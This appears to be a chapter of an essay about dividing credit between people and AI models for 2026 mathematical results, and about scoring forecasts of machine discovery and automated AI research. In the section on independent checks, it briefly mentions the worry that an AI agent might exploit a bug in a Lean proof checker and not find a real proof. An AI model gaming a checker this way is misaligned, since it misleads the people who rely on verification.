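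Credit for a scientific result is confusing partly because the word can mean three things: who or what did which part of the work, who is responsible if the result turns out to be wrong, and who receives the money or the reputation. These may be different people, as when a junior cook invents a famous dish, the restaurant's owner answers to the health inspector, and the head chef collects the award. A forecaster can learn what a machine can do only from the first meaning, but public statements about credit usually mix it with the other two.

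### AlphaFold as an instrument

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020, its second version far outperformed its rivals in a competition based on shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet published. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

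The prize committee treated AlphaFold as the winners' tool, and the way the work was done mostly supports that. Biochemists had posed the problem of predicting protein shapes decades earlier. People designed the network and trained it on about 170,000 known shapes, many of which had taken experimenters months or years to work out. AlphaFold then made the predictions by itself, eventually for about 200 million proteins, which no team could have done by hand, but it could not do any other task.

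The prize is a poor record even of what the people did. The main paper on the 2020 system has 34 authors, and a Nobel Prize can have at most three winners. The experimenters who measured the shapes used for training got no share. The prize went to people who built the system, not to people who used it. If the Clay Mathematics Institute applied that principle to its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, the money would go to the people who trained Claude, and Alpöge might get nothing for using it.

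### Ten proofs for about $2,000

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes its proofs to an internal version of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. The problems range from how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions to a question about lattices that matters for cryptography. OpenAI puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, based on its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post from 1 August, gives the cost as less than $2,000 per problem, which could make the total ten times higher. Either figure is far less than the salary of a mathematician who spends years on one of these problems.

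Neither figure includes the failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison wanted to know how many there were and to see the prompts.

OpenAI states that Astra generated the mathematical arguments. People used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean. The staff take responsibility for correctness, but the company objects to "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" because this would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is.

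The word "entirely" is doubtful. One of the ten proofs concerns games in which two players, who cannot talk to each other but may share entangled quantum particles, answer a referee's questions. It deals with how quickly the players' chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once, if they can't be sure of winning a single round. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that this chance falls at least polynomially, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially. For example, with 100 rounds, a chance that falls like 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, is 1 per cent, while one that shrinks by a tenth with each round is about 0.003 per cent.

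In a reaction that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yuen said that Astra's proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and gets past the limits of that paper's strategy with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew between them. Yuen had meant to return to the problem for ten years, and had tried GPT-5.5 on it only a month earlier without much progress. Astra made the advance that Yuen had wanted to make, but it built on Yuen's earlier work.

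Mathematicians normally build on one another's results and acknowledge this with citations. The mathematicians Steven Miller and Francesco Fournier-Facio complained that OpenAI had failed to cite earlier work. A missing citation doesn't make a proof wrong, and the result may still be new. But it makes the machine's contribution look larger than it was, which matters to anyone trying to judge how much the next model could contribute. Omitting citations is also inconsistent with OpenAI's argument that honesty rules out giving people credit for a machine's proof, because honesty also requires crediting the people whose results the machine used.

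Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, a rival model, and reported after 24 hours that it had solved five of them. He said the model worked autonomously from a generic prompt, with no internet access and with precautions against leaks. So those five problems, at least, probably did not need special guidance from OpenAI's staff.

The experiment also suggests that choosing the problems mattered a good deal. Mowshowitz points out that once people know which problems one model can solve, other models can often solve them too. Knowing that a problem has been solved is a reason to keep trying, and Astra did not have that help. A fairer comparison would give both models a long list of problems that neither had solved, with the same budget for each.

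### The missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced its proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Lausson (2026) reports in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that at first only five physicists could read the proof, including a Nobel laureate and the physicist who wrote the problem's official statement.

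The committee accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. The hard part for the committee was judging whether the theorem was the one that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

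That counts in the machine's favour because someone other than OpenAI had set the tests. It also means people did an essential part of the work after the proof existed. With the Robbins problem, McCune knew exactly which equation would count as success before EQP ran, whereas here five leading physicists had to work out what would count as success while judging the answer.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier human work. The omission was serious because the whole construction depended on that work. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the model had done much more by itself than it had.

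People will also have to explain what the result means. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes Gross as chairing a collaboration to interpret the AI's work, which extends beyond the pure theory to the forces and particles of the Standard Model. The committee held the proof back while it checked the mathematics and the attribution, a decision that caused considerable controversy. On 25 November it released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

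### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

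*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement, which is unusually specific about who contributed which idea. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. To limit the number of points of a certain kind, Stepanov looked for a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, so there can be at most 100 points. But if the polynomial is zero ten times over at each point, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is at 3, there can be at most ten. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the method powerful.

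Finding multiplicity is difficult because it involves differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and guided them to the right counterpart in the full problem. This led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift substitutes for some extra multiplicity.

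Alpöge singles out Claude for the length of the chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts in a row, which is 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

As a mathematician, Alpöge had every reason to claim the best ideas for himself, so his crediting one to Claude makes his account somewhat more credible. But he works for Anthropic, which benefits when Claude gets the credit. His statement is still more useful than Lenat's 60/40 split with EURISKO, because he names steps that other people can ask about. It is probably least reliable on Claude's share, because Claude drew up the accompanying timeline and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in which Claude took the lead.

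The timeline also includes a third contributor, OpenAI. It begins on 6 October with OpenAI's "Stepanov determinant" result and ends about six weeks later, on 16 November, with the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI model helped to provide the starting point, and crediting the proof to "Alpöge and Claude" or to "Claude" alone leaves that out.

### What the independent checks established

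Within a day of the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is the standard library of mathematics written in Lean.) They applied four tests that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out the week before:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
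2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth test mattered because people had found several bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. But he had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept false proofs, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

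Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude only operated the checking programs, whose results did not depend on its judgment, and other people got the same results. Sutherland also notes that the "generalised" hypothesis in the proof covers only one family of relatives of Riemann's function, the Dirichlet L-functions.

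The checks make the 17-million-line proof about as certain as mathematics gets, but people who accept it describe its origin differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on "this achievement" and did not mention Claude. Yates writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge proved it with Claude's assistance. Mowshowitz's title puts Claude first, and Breitner calls it an "AI-written proof" that Alpöge published. Someone counting machine discoveries from these descriptions could count this proof as one discovery, half a discovery or none.

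Quanta Magazine, as summarised by Torres, contrasts the months of repeated, expert-guided work Alpöge did with Claude against OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. On that evidence, the Riemann proof shows what an outstanding number theorist can do with Claude, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude can do when someone who knows no number theory asks for a proof. To measure the difference, Anthropic could give the same model, with only the mathematics available on 6 October, to several other number theorists and several people outside the field.

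### A paper signed by Claude

Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a smaller space that a transformation maps into itself, like the axis of a spinning globe, which stays in place while the rest of the globe moves. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a particular infinite-dimensional space called Hilbert space must have one, not counting the whole space and the single point zero. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no.

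The paper on the invariant subspace problem carries Claude's signature. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. People had also posed the problem decades earlier and established that it mattered.

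A person announced one of these results and a model signed the other, though both came from the same company within two weeks. The difference may well reflect the work fairly, since Alpöge describes steering Claude, while the researchers' reported part in the second result was to check it. But a signature is weak evidence of how the work was divided, because it doesn't show what the prompt contained, how many attempts failed, or how many other famous problems the model had tried.

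The table compares the five cases.

| Question | AlphaFold | Astra's ten proofs | Yang–Mills | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People | OpenAI, from known open problems | People, who had made it a prize problem | Alpöge | People, who had left it open for decades |
| Who supplied the representation? | People, who designed the network and its inputs | Earlier papers, then Astra | Earlier human work, then OpenAI's model | Alpöge and an OpenAI result, then Claude | People, in the standard terms of the field |
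| Who searched? | AlphaFold | Astra | OpenAI's model | Claude, with Alpöge steering | Claude |
| Who selected the results? | AlphaFold, which rates its own confidence | OpenAI | OpenAI | Alpöge | Anthropic |
| Who checked them? | Experimenters | Lean and OpenAI's staff | Lean, then the committee | Lean and independent checkers | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |
| Who said what they meant? | Biologists | OpenAI, then specialists such as Yuen | The committee | Alpöge, then other number theorists | Mathematicians |

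In all five cases, people posed the problem and a machine did most or all of the searching. The cases differed, especially in how general the system was and how much people steered it, but the credit differed far more. AlphaFold got no share of a Nobel Prize, while Claude was the sole signatory of a paper.

### Can a machine be an author?

Mathematicians and other scientists are now arguing about what the rules should be. OpenAI mentions the signers of the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics among those concerned about AI's impact on mathematics. The company expressed respect for them, then argued against listing people as authors on Astra's proofs.

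*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) gives the main argument for allowing only humans as authors. An author must be morally responsible for a contribution, and an AI agent can't be held responsible for anything, so it can't be an author, however much of the research it did. Pennock would not call such an agent a "scientist" either, and argues that the people who use it must oversee it carefully, disclose accurately what it contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

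The argument against naming a model as an author has some force. When OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error, people had to make that decision, and readers needed somebody to complain to. Putting a model's name on a paper could let a company take credit for the results and blame the model for the mistakes.

But it is less obvious that every author must be able to answer for the work. Journals keep scientists' names on papers published after their deaths. Pennock could reasonably reply that a dead scientist was responsible while doing the work, and that the surviving co-authors can answer for it now. But then accountability requires only that someone named on the paper can answer for it, not that everyone can.

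One argument for naming the machine is honesty. If a model found a proof and a person typed the question, calling the person the author misleads readers about who found it. It could also get that person a job or a prize ahead of somebody who proved a smaller theorem unaided. And if the paper names the exact model, other people can run it again, and referees know which kinds of mistake to look for.

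The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pennock wants accurate disclosure of what the machine did, and OpenAI's staff accept responsibility for the proofs. Their remaining dispute is mostly over the word "author", which has always meant both whoever did the work and whoever answers for it. Until recently, these were nearly always the same people. A journal could avoid the dispute by naming a person who guarantees the paper and separately listing who or what produced each part.

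*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) describes in detail how people and models divided the work. Its disclosure statement says that people had the main ideas by February 2026 and presented them in talks that spring. It lists by number the seven lemmas and propositions that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove, and says that people carefully reviewed each one. The models also searched the literature, proofread and tidied the prose. A reader can look up the seven results and judge how hard they were. The statement is still the authors' own account, but it is far more informative than any byline.

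### Why bylines and announcements mislead in opposite directions

Responsibility is useless to a forecaster because it stays with people however much machines improve. Under Pennock's rule, a paper needs human authors whether a model only corrected the spelling or chose the question, found the proof and wrote the text, so the names on the paper would be the same in both cases.

Rewards depend on rules that people often wrote for other purposes. The Clay Institute has not decided what to do about its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute's decision will not change what Claude contributed in November.

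Worse, rewards give people a reason to misreport how a result was produced. If prizes and jobs go only to people who did the work themselves, a mathematician has a reason to play down what the model did. A company that sells the model has a reason to play down what its staff did, what earlier mathematicians had already proved, and how often the model failed. Both can do this by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

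Suppose mathematicians publish 100 important theorems in a year. For 40 of them, a model found the whole argument after somebody typed in the question. For another 30, a person had the decisive idea and a model worked out the details. People proved the last 30 without AI. The correct number of machine discoveries is 40, but counting bylines gives zero if journals allow only human authors, and counting announcements gives 70 if companies announce every theorem their models contributed to. If the correct number rises to 60 the next year, the byline count will still be zero, and the announcement count may still be 70 if the extra 20 are theorems for which people would previously have supplied the idea.

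Even an accurate account of how a result came about may not let us divide the credit into percentages. If a safe needs two keys, we can't assign each key a share of the opening. Lenat said that neither he nor EURISKO could have won the tournament alone, and the same may be true of Alpöge and Claude. Forecasters can ask more useful questions, such as whether a less skilled person would have got the result with the same model, or the same person with last year's model. Alpöge's rerun of the Astra problems is a rough version of the first test, and Yuen's failed attempt with GPT-5.5 is a rough version of the second. Each took one person very little time, so the companies could easily run such tests properly and publish the results with each announcement.

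## How well did people forecast machine discovery?

Disputes about credit also make forecasts hard to score, because whether a machine discovered something can depend on who is judged to have done the work. Still, the most famous early forecast was far too optimistic, and several from 2025 were too cautious.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who would later work on BACON, gave a lecture he had written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. It appeared in a journal in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the main passages. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, that critics would admire computer music, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

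Simon had some grounds for this. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and other people's programs played a fair game of checkers or designed small electric motors. But logicians already knew the theorems, and Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the 1968 deadline. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important and how much of the work the computer has to do.

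| What the computer has to do | First good example | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| Check more cases than people could check by hand, as part of proving an important theorem | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 8 |
| Find a proof that good mathematicians had looked for without success | Robbins problem, 1996 | 28 |
| Settle a question that leading mathematicians consider important | Unit-distance conjecture, 2026 | 58 |
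| Think of an important theorem and also prove it | No clear example by December 2026 | At least 58 |

In 2002, Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* assessed the prediction and took "discover and prove" literally. The computer had to think of the theorem as well as prove it, and mathematicians had to consider the theorem important. Colton counted the Robbins result as important, which is generous, but people had proposed it, not a computer. A program called Graffiti had interested mathematicians with its conjectures about graphs, but it could not prove them. Other programs had found and proved theorems about groups, but these were small results that few mathematicians would call important. One reason Colton gave for the shortfall was that far more researchers had worked on proving theorems than on programs that form concepts and conjectures.

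That standard is stricter than the one we apply to people. Andrew Wiles gets full credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, although Fermat had stated the theorem about 350 years earlier. If machines should be judged the same way, Simon and Newell's prediction came true in May 2026.

### Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050

At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 participants estimated when there would be an even chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports their answer as 2045. They also expected AI to pass an exam for nine-year-olds in 2030. That date was too late, since by 2025 AI models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

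The Nobel Turing Challenge has a similar date. It aims to develop "AI systems capable of automating Nobel-quality discoveries" by 2050. In August 2026 King, who has built two robot scientists, wrote that "Progress is ahead of schedule". Neither the goal nor King's statement is a forecast that anyone can score. A goal gives no probability, and people often set goals they expect to miss.

A judge would also have to decide what counts as reaching the goal. AlphaFold's predictions helped people win a Nobel Prize, so a lenient judge could say that a machine did so in 2020, thirty years early. King would disagree, because he does not regard prediction alone as scientific autonomy. He thinks machines can already do the separate parts of science, and the remaining problem is to combine them in one system.

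### The 2025 panel and the Millennium problems

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a question that was easier to score. It recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations to make regular forecasts about AI (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem". The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of these seven famous problems, and people had solved one by then.

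LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts. Their median answer was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2040 ranging from 30 to 81 per cent. The 58 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave similar answers.

The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Optimists also pointed out that computers can check mathematics and that models were improving quickly on hard tests.

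The pessimists replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career and probably requires new concepts. They also noted that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

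*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about a year after the panel answered. Hassabis had predicted the right problem and was off by only a few months, though a rival company solved it first. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been called "very far away," followed in November, fifteen months after the panel.

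### How to score the panel

A common way to score a forecast is to count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, subtract the forecast probability from the outcome, and square the difference. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

| Forecast | Squared error if the answer is yes | Squared error if it is no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (median for 2027) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
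| 20% (median for 2030) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 30% (lower quartile for 2040) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 60% (median for 2040) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 81% (upper quartile for 2040) | 0.04 | 0.66 |

If the Riemann proof meets the panel's wording, an expert who answered 30 per cent to the 2040 question has a squared error of 0.49, and one who answered 81 per cent has a squared error of about 0.04.

The "yes" outcome favours the 81 per cent forecast over the 30 per cent one, because it was 2.7 times as likely if 81 per cent was right (0.81 ÷ 0.30). Anyone who had considered the two figures equally credible should now give the higher one a probability of about 73 per cent. That is a moderate shift, and it does not show that 30 per cent was a bad forecast, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. The outcome is also very weak evidence about which expert will be right on the panel's other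 questions, such as drug discovery or electricity use. The Navier–Stokes proof is not a second independent test, because the same rapid improvement in models led to both results.

The 2030 forecasts look worse. If mathematicians working without AI kept solving Millennium problems at the historical rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one more solution in five years would be about 18 per cent. Half the panel put the chance of AI contributing to a solution by 2030 at or below that figure, or only slightly above it.

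Part of that caution came from the rules for resolving the question. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. No proof from 2026 can meet these conditions by the end of 2027, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no, even though the mathematics was finished a year earlier.

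Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, noticed the rule and answered 2 per cent for 2027, 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. His squared error for 2027 will probably be 0.0004, which is nearly perfect, but both the 2 per cent and its score reflect his careful reading of the rules rather than his opinion of AI.

Other evidence also suggests that forecasters have recently been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* covers an earlier tournament, in which 38 questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. According to Williams, even after Navier–Stokes, superforecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently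 speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did a little better. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. He recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

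### Does joint work count?

*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement that he had found the proof "working with Claude". The panel's question allows for this, because it only requires AI to "substantially assist". For the assistance to count as substantial, five specialists would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

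Claude's idea of using a very long chain of theta lifts looks original and important. The last condition is harder to judge because, Williams reports, mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is right, people could have settled the Riemann hypothesis by themselves. The specialists could still decide that nobody would have found Claude's argument, so the answer would probably still be yes, though the case for it would be weaker.

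The experts also interpreted the word "substantially" in the question differently. LEAP found that those who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those who gave low ones tended to require much more. This difference explains some of the gap between 30 and 81 per cent. An optimist who scores well may have understood AI better or may just have used a looser definition.

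In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the forecasting site Metaculus asks when an AI system "operating independently" will solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median answer among just 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof would not count, because Alpöge steered the work.

### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, about whether AI could match the best work in Litt's field by March 2030. AI would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 issues of *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the best mathematics journals. It would have to do so autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper.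 Litt would be the judge (Besiroglu 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*).

Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, so he would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won. The bet made financial sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25 per cent chance of succeeding.

That July, after AI models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, Litt asked whether this put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" in a post quoted by Willison (2025). The proof came sixteen months later. Litt's answer was more reasonable than it now looks, because he was asking what one contest result showed, and he added that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

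He explained the obstacles in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months and had not solved problems that required creativity. He doubted that they made mathematicians more than one or two per cent more productive, and he suspected that colleagues who reported large gains had not measured them.

By February 2026 Daniel Litt had changed his mind, writing "I now expect to lose this bet" in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He conceded in August, after OpenAI released Astra's ten proofs, less than eighteen months into the five-year bet.

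Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* records what the professor thought he had got wrong. He had expected models to do mathematics more as people do, so that a model that could write one *Annals* paper could write any. Instead, they became very good at a small part of what mathematicians do. They still lacked many human skills, but were so far ahead in others, such as knowing the literature, that they could often manage without the missing ones.

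Litt conceded the bet because he expected to lose, although AI had not yet met the terms. In August he said it still had not met them, though he thought it soon would. The Riemann proof would not have settled the bet either. The bet therefore shows how much one well-informed sceptic changed his mind, even though he had a financial reason not to.

| Forecast | What the AI has to do | Does the Riemann proof count? |
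|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | "Discover and prove" a theorem | No, if it matters that Riemann proposed it |
| Expert panel, 2025 | "Solve or substantially assist" | Probably, once the Clay Institute accepts the proof |
| Metaculus | Solve the problem "operating independently" | No, because Alpöge steered the work |
| Litt and Besiroglu, 2025 | Write a paper without detailed mathematical guidance | No, for the same reason |

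### When will AI research be automated?

The forecasts that now matter most are about AI doing AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal, like the Nobel Turing Challenge, but OpenAI has more influence over whether it is met because it controls the money and computers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in optimism, and in practice will decide for itself whether it has succeeded.

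The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has no such product to sell, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

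The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil argued in 2025 that AI research depends on both good ideas and computing power for experiments. If so, in a company with a million automated researchers, most would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

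Some of the gap between 2030 and 2040 comes from definitions, since full automation covers much more than research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two descriptions sound almost alike. But Patel and Erdil also disagree about much the same event. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, while Erdil gives only a one-in-five chance that an intelligence explosion will take AI past them slightly before then.

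Patel and Erdil probably disagree mainly about how far results in mathematics generalize to other work. Litt told Epoch AI that mathematics was not special, and that the main obstacle there, as elsewhere, was models' inability to carry out long tasks. If he was right, a model that can work its way to a major proof should soon be able to run a long research project, which supports Patel. But Litt's later explanation supports Erdil. Models compensated for their weaknesses in mathematics partly by knowing the whole literature, and a computer could check their proofs cheaply. Someone deciding which large model to train next has much less relevant literature to draw on, and may have to spend a great deal of money to find out whether the decision was right.

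Nobody has a record of accurately forecasting when AI research will be fully automated, because it hasn't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of forecasts with known outcomes a general weakness of the field. They also report that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted to earlier dates. That agreement is some evidence for shorter timelines, but it is weaker than it seems because the forecasters all read the same news.

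### Do inflated claims justify a discount?

People have often exaggerated machine discoveries, but the exaggerated claims they remember are not a fair sample, which is one reason not to discount every new claim by a similar amount. Writers have quoted Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction for decades because it was bold and failed. Hardly anybody quotes Fortune (1958), which correctly wrote in the same year that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, almost none expected human-level AI within ten years, and the most popular answer was more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom had to recover this result from a brief passage in one of Michie's papers.

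Selective memory can badly distort a base rate. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are inflated, and writers keep retelling 20 of those but only 10 of the 70 sound ones. A reader who remembers only the retold claims will believe two thirds were inflated, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

The systems also differ too much to share one base rate. AM stalled because its Lisp definitions grew too long, and A-Lab's software could not tell a known compound from a new one. Neither problem affects whether a language model's proof is correct. Anyone who dismissed OpenAI's later claims about mathematics because of the Erdős announcement of October 2025 would have been wrong about the unit-distance result of May 2026, which outside mathematicians supported, unlike the October claim.

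From one system to the next, the people who announce results still choose their best examples, leave out failures and say little about their own part in the work. Forecasters therefore have most reason to discount claims about autonomy and any success rate given without the number of attempts. They also have reason to discount claims of novelty until specialists have searched the literature, but almost no reason to doubt the correctness of a proof that several independent programs have checked.

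An inflated claim is also a poor reason to expect slow progress. In a 2020 post about Simon and Newell, Conversable Economist suggested that the most expert people may be so excited by advances in their field that they understate its difficulties. That fits 1957 well, but applying it in 2025 would have meant dismissing Hassabis, whose timing was far better than the panel's. Exaggerated claims and overly cautious forecasts can even occur together. In October 2025, OpenAI staff exaggerated what GPT-5 had done when they announced ten solutions that it had only looked up. A month earlier, the panel was giving AI a 20 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and most of its experts underestimated what GPT-5's successors would do within a year.

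## How much of AI research do AI systems now do?

Patel and Erdil disagree about when AI will take over AI research completely, but some evidence now shows how much of it AI already does. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published figures on their own work. At OpenAI, researchers gave agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) two-to-four-hour tasks, and the agents completed nearly half of them without human help. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its research overall.

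### Why AI research suits automation

Most experiments in AI research need only a computer, unlike Adam's tests on yeast. This let The AI Scientist go from idea to paper. An agent can run many experiments at once if there are enough chips, and each one usually ends in a score.

Scores also help improve the agents. Epoch AI points out in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that easily checked tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

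AI research contains plenty of both kinds. OpenAI divides the work into six phases, using a classification by Epoch AI.

| Phase | Example | How people can tell whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which model to train next | Perhaps only after an expensive training run, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out |
| Design | Planning an experiment | Partly by running it |
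| Build | Writing training code | By running and testing it |
| Run | Watching a training run for faults | Usually within hours or days |
| Analyse | Explaining why a score rose | By doing more experiments |
| Communicate | Reporting a finding to colleagues | By asking the colleagues |

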